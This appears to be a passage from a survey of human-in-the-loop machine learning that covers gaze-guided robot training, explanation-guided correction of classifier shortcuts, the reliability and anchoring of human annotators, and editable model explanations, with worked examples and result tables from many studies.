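Recording gaze takes no extra effort from someone who is already demonstrating the task, and it can show them looking at the next object before they reach for it. But the demonstrator has to be able to do the task, whereas an EXPAND trainer only needs to recognise a mistake and its cause. Some looks are also idle, so it makes more sense to treat gaze as a weak preference for what the person looked at than as evidence that everything else is irrelevant.

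Selecting objects is probably the best choice when a good detector exists, since it takes little effort and still records a deliberate judgement. It works less well when only part of an object matters, such as the handle of a drawer. None of these studies compared the formats with the same people and tasks, so they don't show which format is most useful per hour of a person's time.

### How much of the benefit is human?

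The two gaze studies also replaced gaze with other targets for the model's attention. The simulated tasks in this table are one of the four sets.

| Target for attention | Pani and Yang, simulated tasks | Pani and colleagues, six real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 59.5% |
| All patches equally | 57.1% | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | not tested | 55.5% |
| Predicted gaze, still images | 86.3% | not tested |
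| Predicted gaze, first-person video | 95.5% | 67.2% |
| The same predictor, adjusted with recorded gaze | 94.8% | not tested |
| The operator's own gaze | not tested | 73.5% |

Predicted gaze is a better comparison than equally spread attention, which pushes the model to look at the whole table and is bound to do harm. On the real tasks, predicted gaze added 7.7 points and real gaze added 14, so a laboratory without an eye tracker could get more than half of the benefit. That benefit also comes from people, because the predictor learned from the gaze of other people doing other things.

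The type of gaze seems to matter more than whether it is human. The predictor for still images also learned from human gaze, but it added only 0.4 points. Adjusting the video predictor with newly recorded gaze didn't help, perhaps because those participants were watching a simulated robot rather than controlling one.

Neither study compared gaze with software that marks the objects named in the instruction. EXPAND's oracle did something similar without human input, and *$A^3$-VLA* marks the target object automatically. Such marks might work as well as gaze for "put the cup on the plate". They would probably work less well for "open the rice cooker", because the robot has to press a button that the instruction doesn't mention. Gaze raised success on that task from 55% to 71%, and in the researchers' example the trained model paid more attention to the button.

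## Does correcting a classifier's explanation correct its reasoning?

A classifier can give the right answer for a reason that its developers would reject, as when a horse classifier relied on a source tag in the corner of the photograph. Correcting the label can't fix this, because "horse" was already right. In *explanation-guided learning*, the model predicts a label and displays a saliency map, a person marks what should or shouldn't count, and the model trains again with those marks as a second training signal.

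*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this loop, a program called EluciDebug. It showed people which words it used to separate work emails from personal ones, and let them raise or lower a word's importance directly. A deep network has no single setting for "source tag", so people have to correct it through training.

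*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced CAIPI, a version of the loop that works with any classifier. The program picks an image, often one it is unsure about, and shows a person its predicted label and its map. If both are right, the person does nothing. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the map highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part.

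### A penalty on the map

One way to use the marks is to add a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{explanation}}.$$

The first term measures errors in the labels. The second measures how far the model's explanation differs from the person's marks, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the gradient as the explanation. If $A_{nd}$ is 1 where a person has marked feature $d$ of input $n$ as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, their penalty is

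$$L_{\text{explanation}} = \sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2.$$

Ross and colleagues' method pushes the gradient towards zero at features marked as irrelevant and does not constrain it elsewhere. They chose not to require large gradients at relevant features, because a confident model can have a small gradient everywhere and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

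Suppose a horse classifier has two features, the animal's shape $x_1$ and the source tag $x_2$. Both are 1 in every training photograph of a horse and −1 in every other photograph. The classifier computes $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and gives "horse" the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. With two classes, the gradient inside the penalty is $(1 - 2p)\,w_d$, so marking the tag as irrelevant adds $(1 - 2p)^2 w_2^2$ to the loss. The table compares three classifiers, with $\lambda = 1$.

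| Weights (shape, tag) | Prediction loss | Penalty | Total | Probability of "horse" for a horse without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.13 | 2.32 | 2.45 | 0.12 |

The three classifiers make identical predictions on every training photograph, so they fit the labels equally well. The penalty favours the first, the only one that recognises an untagged horse. Ordinary weight regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, would favour the second, because dividing the weight between two features makes that sum smaller.

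It is hard to choose $\lambda$. Engineers usually pick such settings by testing accuracy on held-out images, but if those images contain the same shortcut, a model scores higher by using it. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda$ until the two terms are about equal in size. With a much higher $\lambda$, the network does no better than guessing.

### Changing the examples instead

CAIPI turns a correction into new training images. It copies the photograph, keeps the label, and randomises or replaces the part that the person marked. For the horse classifier, one copy has the shape of a horse but no tag ($x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$) and the label "horse". The prediction losses on this copy are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 for the three classifiers in the table, so ordinary training now distinguishes between them without any penalty on a map.

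This method works with models that have no usable gradient. But someone has to decide how to replace the marked part, whereas the gradient penalty needs only its location.

### Early successes

Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit. When the shades were random in testing, the network's accuracy was only 55%, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on ordinary digits. Penalising the gradient inside the squares restored accuracy to the ordinary level.

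Teso and Kersting repeated the experiment with pictures of clothing. Without corrections, test accuracy was 48%. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised it to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, about the same as with the gradient penalty.

Marking only some of the images can be enough. In a task with tiny coloured pictures that two rules could solve, Ross and colleagues made a network switch rules by marking about 1,000 pictures, 5% of the training set. Fifty were enough when every training step included some of them. When nobody knows the right reason, Ross and colleagues suggest training several networks in turn, penalising each one wherever the earlier ones had large gradients, and letting an expert choose between them. With the grey squares, the second network had already recovered the lost accuracy.

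In the experiments with squares, the researchers planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew where it was and could test the network without it. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the gradient penalty to the real source tags in the horse photographs. The new maps no longer highlighted the tags, but accuracy across five classes fell from 78% to 73%. Some of that loss may be harmless, if the tags had also been helping the model on the test photographs. The maps are weak evidence that the network stopped using the tags, because training directly penalised maps that highlighted them.

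### When irrelevant marks worked just as well

In visual question answering, a model gets a photograph and a question such as "What colour is the banana?". Models often learn to answer "yellow" without using the photograph. A test called VQA-CPv2 exposes this by changing how common each answer is between training and testing. Two methods, HINT and SCR, improved accuracy on it by 8 to 10 points by training models to be more sensitive to the image regions people considered relevant.

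Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained the models with wrong importance scores. In one version they inverted people's scores, so the least relevant regions got the highest. In another they drew new random scores on every pass through the data.

| Marks | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
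| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| From people | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, redrawn each time | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

The source of the marks made no significant difference to test accuracy. All the versions did worse on the training questions, which suggests that the benefit came from *regularisation*, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. A model that has learned "bananas are yellow" less thoroughly will do better on a test where that answer has become rare, but it should do worse where the answer is still common. With people's marks, both methods did lower accuracy, from 64.4% to 61.3%, on a version of the test where the common answers had not changed.

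Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the marks and instead added a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. They applied it to just 1% of the training questions. Test accuracy was 48.9%.

Models trained with people's marks based more of their correct answers on relevant regions than the other versions did, but the share was still only 30% with HINT and 20% with SCR.

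A gain in accuracy therefore isn't evidence that a model learned from the content of the marks. A study also needs a comparison with scrambled marks, like the comparisons with whole-screen blurring and evenly spread attention in the studies of agents and robots.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) made this comparison in *VisFIS* and got a better result. Their method combines penalties on the map with training on altered images. On questions about computer-generated scenes, with the usual answers changed, accuracy was 36.8% without marks, 43.8% with correct marks and 33.3% with random ones. Correct marks also beat random ones by 4 to 5 points on two sets of real photographs. But part of the gain on the generated scenes didn't depend on marks, since training on random parts of each scene reached 39.1%.

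Correct marks may also have seemed useless because these models receive a list of objects from a separate detector instead of pixels, and the detector makes mistakes. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the list contained all the information needed for only 30% of the training questions. If the detector has mistaken a cow for a horse, a mark on that spot teaches the model to answer "cow" when the object is listed as a horse.

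They filled in the missing information during training and tested only on questions where the detector had found everything. With the answers changed, VisFIS added 6.3 points, up from 1.7 with the detector's uncorrected output. A simpler method that aligns attention with the marks went from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.6. These conditions are artificial, because an engineer can't usually repair the detector's output by hand, but the results weaken the case that marks work only as regularisation.

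### Better maps without better predictions

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, used chest X-rays to test whether correcting a classifier's saliency map and correcting its predictions go together. In one task, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital collection in the training data, and 90% came from another in the test data. In the second task, pneumonia was correlated with the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, and the correlation was reversed in the test data.

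The table gives the chance that a network ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It also gives the overlap between the gradient map and the marked region, where 1 is perfect. For the heart task, the marked region was a circle that left out the edges of the image.

| Training | Heart, ranking | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, ranking | Pneumonia, overlap |
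|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the marks shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

GradMask penalises gradients outside the marked area, while ActDiff trains the network to respond internally in the same way whether or not the surroundings are shuffled. For pneumonia, GradMask produced the best maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. ActDiff made the best predictions, though its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. For the heart, shuffling the surroundings gave the best average result, but the maps still highlighted the patients' shoulders.

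Ying and colleagues found a related pattern across 4 million predictions. When an explanation was highly faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time if the explanation matched the marks closely and about 12.5% of the time if it matched poorly. When the explanation was unfaithful, how well it matched the marks was almost unrelated to accuracy. If training improves the match but makes the explanation less faithful, the improvement may mean very little.

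### Three shortcuts and four objectives

In a 2026 study, Dembinsky and colleagues measured predictions and maps separately. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, a background category such as ships, or a colour cast over the whole picture. They then trained networks to name the garment, which was one of ten kinds. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They tested a convolutional network (ResNet18) trained from scratch and a transformer (ViT-B/16) already trained on other photographs.

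The exact outline of the garment served as the person's marks. The researchers took four training objectives from VisFIS and added each to the ordinary loss:

| Objective | What it trains the network to do | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Name the garment on a plain background | $\text{CrossEntropy}(f(x_e), y)$ |
| Uncertainty | Give all ten labels equal probability when the garment is hidden | $\text{KL}(f(x_u), \text{uniform})$ |
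| Invariance | Keep the map inside the outline | $\lVert \xi \odot (1 - E) \rVert_1$ |
| Alignment | Make the map match the outline | $1 - \cos(\xi, E)$ |

Here $y$ is the correct label, $x_e$ is the image with only the garment, $x_u$ is the image without it, $\xi$ is the gradient map and $E$ is the outline. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first two objectives change the training images, as CAIPI does, and the last two penalise the map.

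The main test assigned the shortcuts at random, so a network could no longer benefit from them. Sufficiency, which trains on the marked object alone, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, compared with at most 1.6 for Invariance and Alignment. Invariance and Alignment improved the maps by up to 14 points, while Sufficiency had a smaller effect. Uncertainty rarely improved accuracy or the maps.

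The gains in accuracy may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ for each setting by its accuracy on this same test. That makes the small gains from penalising maps look even weaker. The conclusions were the same for the convolutional network and the transformer, although the transformer performed better to begin with and had less room to improve.

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on images with only the garment or only the shortcut. With the Sufficiency objective, the networks relied more on the garment when the shortcut was a square or a background that usually matched the garment. The other objectives had less consistent effects. Combining all four sometimes made the networks rely much less on the shortcut, but it often greatly reduced accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked, and the combination didn't deliver the sum of the separate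 benefits.

### How a network can display the right map and keep the shortcut

A gradient map describes only small changes to the input. Suppose the horse classifier's score depends on the brightness of the source tag. The score is 0 up to a brightness of 0.4, rises to 1 at 0.6, and stays there. If the tag's brightness is either 0 or 1 in every training photograph, the gradient for the tag is always 0, and so is the penalty. But erasing the tag changes the score from 1 to 0. The two-feature classifier could not avoid the penalty this way, because a linear model's gradient is the same for every input.

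Another loophole is that Dembinsky and colleagues scaled each map before applying Invariance or Alignment, so only its proportions mattered. Suppose the gradients, ignoring their signs, add up to 40 on the coloured square and 60 on the garment. If the network becomes more sensitive to individual pixels of the garment, and their total rises to 360, the square's share falls from 40% to 10%, even though the square's effect on the answer can stay the same.

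The study doesn't establish which route its networks took, but results from other attribution methods suggest they hadn't fully switched to the garment. A full switch should have shown up in all six methods. The improvement carried over to the other gradient methods, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, but it was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which test altered inputs.

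Dembinsky and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Agreement with the marks might be a useful sign of good reasoning in a network trained without them, but it is much weaker evidence once training has optimised for it.

A network could improve and still have misleading maps. When the square matched the garment 95% of the time, the combined objective made the convolutional network more accurate and less reliant on the square, and its maps shifted to the garment. But the maps became less faithful on a test that removes pixels in order of importance. The researchers suggest that the maps had shifted more than the network's behaviour had. The original maps scored well on this test partly because they correctly highlighted the square.

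### Why a colour cast survives masking

Cutting out the garment removes a square in the corner and almost all of the background, but not a colour cast. If most shirts in the training set have a red tint, the cut-out shirt is still red, so the network can still use the tint while it trains on the "correct" region. A map that highlights only the shirt would be faithful and would match the marks perfectly, because both record only location and the shortcut is a colour. With this shortcut, the gains from Sufficiency were smaller and less regular.

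X-rays can have the same problem. Viviano and colleagues point out that none of their methods is guaranteed to remove misleading features inside the marked region. For example, if one hospital's scanner made lungs look slightly brighter, the difference would appear inside the area that a doctor would mark.

Randomising the tint while keeping the label would probably work better than masking, but someone would first have to discover that colour was the problem.

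### Gender classification

Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, compared CAIPI, Ross and colleagues' penalty and a hybrid of the two on ordinary photographs. They selected 1,830 pictures, each showing one person, half labelled male and half female, and used existing outlines of the people in place of human feedback. CAIPI made one to five copies of each selected picture with an altered background. The table shows some of the results, including the overlap between the Grad-CAM map and the person's outline.

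| Training | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 74.6% | 0.32 |
| CAIPI, one copy of uncertain pictures | 75.4% | 0.34 |
| CAIPI, five copies of confident pictures | 66.1% | 0.50 |
| Gradient penalty, confident pictures | 71.1% | 0.33 |
| Hybrid, one copy of confident pictures | 73.3% | 0.49 |

Accuracy fell in 20 of the 22 set-ups. The gain from CAIPI in the second row is only one or two more test pictures classified correctly. Some loss would be acceptable if the models had stopped using a shortcut that worked on the test pictures. But the study had no test in which backgrounds were unrelated to gender, so its results don't show whether accuracy fell for that reason or because the corrections simply made the models worse.

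Satriani and colleagues also report fairer results, because the mistakes were more evenly divided between women and men. Women accounted for 53.8% of the mistakes without corrections and 52.0% with five copies. But the model made more mistakes on both groups. Per 100 pictures, it misclassified about 14 women and 12 men before the corrections, and about 18 women and 16 men afterwards.

The outlines included clothing, so a model could keep associating dresses with women while its map stayed inside the person's outline. As with the colour cast, marking the right region can't stop a model from using a stereotype about what that region contains.

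### When correction works

Correction works best when the model actually relies on a shortcut that can be removed without removing the evidence for the right answer, and when the model can learn to use that evidence instead.

If there is no shortcut to correct, the extra training can make the classifier worse. When Viviano and colleagues removed the link between pneumonia and the X-ray view, ordinary training scored 0.76. Shuffling everything outside the marks reduced the score to 0.50, no better than guessing. ActDiff, the best method when the link was present, scored 0.60. In Dembinsky and colleagues' study, none of the objectives noticeably helped on images without a shortcut.

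Schramowski and colleagues' work on sugar beet shows why the model needs other evidence. They trained networks to detect a leaf disease in small leaf discs on a nutrient gel. One network received ordinary colour images and the other *hyperspectral* images, which record many more wavelengths. The hyperspectral network was 99% accurate, which seemed too good for a difficult task. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the gel around infected leaves instead of the spots on them, and measurements confirmed that the gel reflected light differently when the leaf was infected.

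A plant biologist decided that the gel was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers penalised Grad-CAM values outside the leaf. Accuracy on the original images fell to 95%, but the new maps highlighted the disease spots. To test the network's behaviour without relying on its maps, the team then replaced the gel in the test images with a uniform filling. The correction raised accuracy from 50% to 82% with one filling and from 81% to 87% with another, so penalising a map can change what a network relies on.

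The same penalty didn't fully work on the network given ordinary colour images. That network kept using the gel under every setting the researchers tried. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, where healthy and infected leaves differ more, but the colour network never received those wavelengths. Only about half of the infected leaves had visible spots, so for the rest the gel may have been the best evidence available.

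Whether corrections work can also depend on the type of model. Teso and Kersting gave the same corrections to two simple classifiers learning a rule that involved only a few pixels. The corrections clearly steered the classifier designed to use few features, but had little effect on the one that tends to spread its weight over many.

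## How reliable are the people who mark and correct?

Many experiments on correcting explanations used exact outlines or hand-written rules in place of people. Real annotators disagree with each other, leave things out and are influenced by what is on the screen, and a model trained on their marks can learn these errors.

### Do people mark the same things?

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected marks for about 60,000 pairs of a photograph and a question, such as "Which game is being played?". Online workers saw a blurred photograph and used the mouse to sharpen the parts they needed to see to answer the question. The sharpened areas became a saliency map.

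The researchers collected three maps each for 1,374 of the pairs. They divided every map into a 14 by 14 grid and ranked the squares by importance. Different people's rankings had an average correlation of 0.62. Part of that agreement has little to do with the question. A map that always highlights the middle of the picture had a correlation of 0.46 with people's maps, perhaps because people tend to ask about objects in the middle.

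A model that reproduced one person's map perfectly would therefore match another person's only moderately well. Neither person is necessarily wrong. If a racket and a net both show that the game is tennis, one person may sharpen the racket and the other the net.

### Are the marks complete?

Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. To compare them, they gave the partly sharpened photographs to new people and asked the same questions.

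| What the first person saw | Correct answers from the second person |
|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | 75.2% |
| Blurred photograph and the answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred photograph, the answer and the sharp original | 71.2% |
| No marking (the second person saw the sharp original) | 80.0% |

People who didn't know the answer sometimes stopped searching too early. Asked how many players were in a blurred picture, someone might sharpen two, answer "two" and never find the third. People who knew the answer kept searching. But those who could also see the sharp original produced the least useful marks, probably because they had to imagine what someone without it would need. An expert who marks an X-ray after reading it is in much the same position.

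Marks on text have similar gaps. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested people's rationales from six datasets on several models. If $p(x)$ is the probability a model gives its answer after reading the whole text, $p(r)$ the probability from the marked words alone, and $p(\bar r)$ the probability from the unmarked words alone, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\big(0,\, p(x) - p(r)\big), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \max\big(0,\, p(x) - p(\bar r)\big).$$

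Sufficiency and comprehensiveness should both be high if the marks contain everything the model needs. In one example, the model had to check the release year of the album *No Way Out*. The annotator didn't mark the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another, a Wikipedia comment contained two insults and the annotator marked only one. Sufficiency was 1, but comprehensiveness was 0.001, because the unmarked insult was enough for the model to recognise an attack.

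A method like EXPAND, which treats everything unmarked as irrelevant, would teach the model to ignore the second insult. Instructions can affect how much evidence annotators leave unmarked. The annotators of one set of film reviews were never asked to find all the evidence, and they marked about 11% of the words.

### Enough for a person, but not for a model

Even complete marks may not suit a model, because people fill gaps with what they already know. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), people read only the words that others had marked, and they judged film reviews correctly 99% of the time and answers to reading questions 87% of the time.

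Models did less well with such fragments. RoBERTa, a language model, was the most accurate model that Carton and colleagues tested, but in five of the six datasets the text people marked was less sufficient for it than for much simpler models. In one example, a man "sits" on a couch, and the claim is that he is "laying" down. A person can see the contradiction from those two words alone, but their sufficiency for the model was only 0.002. Some of this may be due to the usual problem with deleting parts of an input.

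Marking also takes time. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) proposed having annotators do more work on each example so that a classifier could learn from fewer examples. In EXPAND's small test with people, trainers who also made marks gave 16% fewer labels. Many online studies pay a fixed amount per task, which gives workers a reason to mark as little as possible.

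### Anchoring on the model's explanation

Showing people the model's explanation gives them something to correct, but it may also sway their judgement. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 36 online workers, who taught a model to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. In *active learning*, software selects the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain, and a person labels them.

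One group saw only the person's profile, the second also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw both, plus a bar chart of the five features that had most influenced the prediction. Everyone labelled 20 profiles for an early model trained on only two examples and 20 for a late model trained on about 200.

| Model | What people saw | Labels that matched the model's prediction | Correct labels |
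|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Profile | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Early | Profile and prediction | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| Early | Profile, prediction and explanation | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| Late | Profile | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Late | Profile and prediction | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| Late | Profile, prediction and explanation | 60.0% | 55.0% |

People agreed with the model more often when they saw more of its output, but they weren't consistently more accurate. The effect of explanations seemed to depend on what people knew. Adding explanations to the predictions helped people who had done well on practice questions, but made those who had done badly more likely to accept wrong predictions. This difference is tentative, because each group had 12 people and the p-values were 0.03 and 0.05. The models improved by similar amounts in all three groups, so any anchoring did them no measurable harm.

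The table also shows that once a model has learned the easy cases, its least certain predictions are on examples that people find hard too. For the late model, only 54% to 59% of people's labels were correct.

Explanations also influenced what people commented on. Most comments made without them were about the person's job. Explanations led people to comment on more features, but only one participant asked for a feature that wasn't on the chart, so a shortcut outside the top five would probably have gone uncorrected. Of 258 comments, 45% contained no usable feedback. The most common kind of useful comment asked for a change in a feature's weight, usually for just one feature and without a number ("marital status should be weighted somewhat less"). Simple ratings may be more useful than they sound, because people rated the explanations of correct predictions higher than those of wrong ones.

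Explanations helped people judge when the model was ready. Compared with people who saw only profiles, those who also saw explanations trusted the early model less and the late model about as much. They reported a higher workload only if they knew something about AI, perhaps because they studied the charts more carefully. People who don't enjoy demanding thinking were less satisfied when they got explanations.

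### Does correcting a model reduce trust in it?

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports an experiment in which 153 people checked 90 photographs where a system had supposedly drawn boxes around faces. One group corrected the boxes and was told that the system would learn from the corrections. The other group only said whether each result was right. The researchers had prepared all the results in advance, including 18 mistakes. People who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, even when its results improved from round to round. The effect was modest, explaining about 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers suggest that people remember mistakes better when they have to fix them.

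The two groups differed in what they did and what they had been told. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these two factors in a study of 107 people that reused some of the earlier data. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. The paper's abstract says that perceived accuracy and trust both fell, but neither effect was statistically significant.

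They then ran two text experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students. A classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted five words, and some participants chose better words. Correcting the words had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy. The online workers took about 25 seconds per passage, compared with 7 seconds per photograph in the first experiment, including breaks and questionnaires.

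Honeycutt and colleagues think that choosing relevant words feels like sharing an opinion, while fixing a box around a face feels like correcting an obvious mistake. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in material, length and difficulty. The more useful result may be that people judged the system's progress poorly. It was right 80% of the time in every round, yet people thought it got worse in the photograph task and better in the text task, so a trainer's impression that corrections are working is weak evidence that they are.

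### Order effects

A person who sees many mistakes early might distrust everything that follows, while one who sees good results first might become careless. Nourani and colleagues previously found both patterns, but their participants couldn't correct the system. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same patterns occur when people correct explanations.

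Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with one face and a box that supposedly marked the area a classifier had used to detect the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, half of the wrong boxes missed the face completely and the other half overlapped it by 25%.

The first experiment had 359 participants and varied whether the model's mistakes came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout one session of 40 images. The model was right 60% of the time overall. The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 images, with a fake update in between. The model's accuracy differed between groups in the first session, but everyone saw the same second session. In the table, overlap runs from 0 to 1, and trust ratings, which also covered perceived accuracy, run from 1 to 7.

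| | Improving model | Constant model | Worsening model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One session:** model's accuracy in each half | 40%, 80% | 60%, 60% | 80%, 40% |
| Overlap of people's boxes with the face | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Overlap with the model's box when it was wrong, difficult images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Trust rating | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| **Two sessions:** model's accuracy in each | 40%, 60% | 60%, 60% | 80%, 60% |
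| Overlap with the face, second session | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Overlap with the face when the model was wrong, second session | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Overlap with the model's box, second session | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Trust rating, second session | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

The clearest order effect was in the first experiment. When the model was wrong about a difficult image, people who had seen most of its mistakes early placed boxes that overlapped less with the model's box, scoring 0.19 compared with 0.24 for the comparison group. Perfectly placed boxes would score about 0.13. Judging by the published spreads, the difference between the groups is about half a standard deviation, which isn't negligible given how much people vary. But it is only five points of overlap, and there was no similar effect on the overall quality of corrections.

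How well people did when the model was wrong also differed slightly with order. In the first experiment, they scored 0.70 with the worsening model and 0.67 with the constant one (p = 0.008), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. In the second, the differences were one or two points. Pesenti and colleagues warn that these effects could be noise, especially as they don't form a consistent pattern. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly in either experiment.

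The difficulty of the images mattered far more than their order. In the first experiment, overlap with the face was 0.88 for easy images and 0.62 for difficult ones. A team that wants better corrections should probably focus on clearer images, more time or a second opinion before it considers order. Shuffling the images takes little effort, though, and telling people when the model has changed may help them judge it afresh.

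These results are reassuring, but only about a narrow task. Everyone knows what a face is, and each image had one correct box. Early impressions might have more influence on a different kind of judgement, such as whether a shadow on an X-ray should count towards a diagnosis.

### Getting better marks

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the model's. Ghai and colleagues suggest this, along with explanations that leave out the prediction, but they tested neither.

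Other people can check the marks. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) describes a process in which annotators mark words, correct any marks that score poorly, and pass the corrections to senior annotators for another score. The marked words must be enough for a person to answer correctly, and must not include any word that could be removed without making the answer harder. These criteria would catch the missing album title, but not the second insult, because one insult is enough to identify an attack.

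Software can also question annotators who seem to contradict themselves. In "skeptical learning", it shows them a similar earlier case that they labelled differently. The labels may not conflict, because people's reasons usually apply only to cases like the one in front of them, as Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Talking Back*. An employer might choose one candidate for their publications and another for their industry experience. Dix and colleagues propose letting the annotator reply with the feature that separates the two cases. The reply could reveal a condition that nobody would think to mark, though it takes more of the annotator's time.

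### Explanations that people and models edit together

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, present CoExplain, a system that lets people rewrite the explanation itself. It shows a model as a decision tree, a flowchart of rules such as "is the house more than 50 years old?". When someone edits the tree, the software converts it into an equivalent neural network and trains that on data, with penalties for straying from the person's rules. It then shows the result as a new tree, which the person can accept, reject or use in part. The person can also limit the software to adjusting thresholds, such as the 50 years.

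In the study, 43 people worked on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They received guideline rules, drawn from different data than the model was trained on, to stand in for expert knowledge. One group could only read the model's tree, another edited it alone, and the third edited it with CoExplain.

| | Read only | Edited alone | Edited with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the model's answer, incomes | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
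| Predicted the model's answer, house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Predicted the model's answer, heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on its original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the guidelines' kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Editing time per task | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editing made people much better at predicting what the model would do, partly because they had helped to build it. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." This is useful to someone who will keep using the edited model, but it doesn't show that editing helps people understand a model they can't change.

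Editing also lowered accuracy on the original kind of data, by 19 points for people who worked alone and 9 points for those who used CoExplain. The study deliberately chose guidelines that conflicted with the training data, so some loss was inevitable. In practice, a team would have to find out whether the expert or the data was right before accepting such a loss.

CoExplain halved the editing time. In a simulation for heart disease, ordinary retraining needed 148 labelled examples to match it, and Chen and colleagues estimate that a person would take 16 minutes to label them. But people accepted about 90% of the software's edits, which may reflect good suggestions or anchoring again. After the software kept removing one participant's rule about a house's age, the participant concluded that "maybe I should just follow the AI".

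The method depends on features that already have names, such as age or cholesterol. For heart traces, Chen and colleagues used software to extract measurements such as the duration of each part of a heartbeat, then built an editable tree from them. A heatmap of pixels would need a similar step before anyone could edit it as rules.

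## How does highlighting work with language models and image generators?

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer, a language model may write several pages, so anyone who wants a saliency map for its output first has to choose which part to explain.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This is classification, so any attribution method for classifiers can produce a map for a single token. But many tokens aren't worth explaining. If a model summarises an email as "The meeting is on Tuesday", the map for "Tuesday" could show where the day came from, while the map for "on" would mostly concern grammar.

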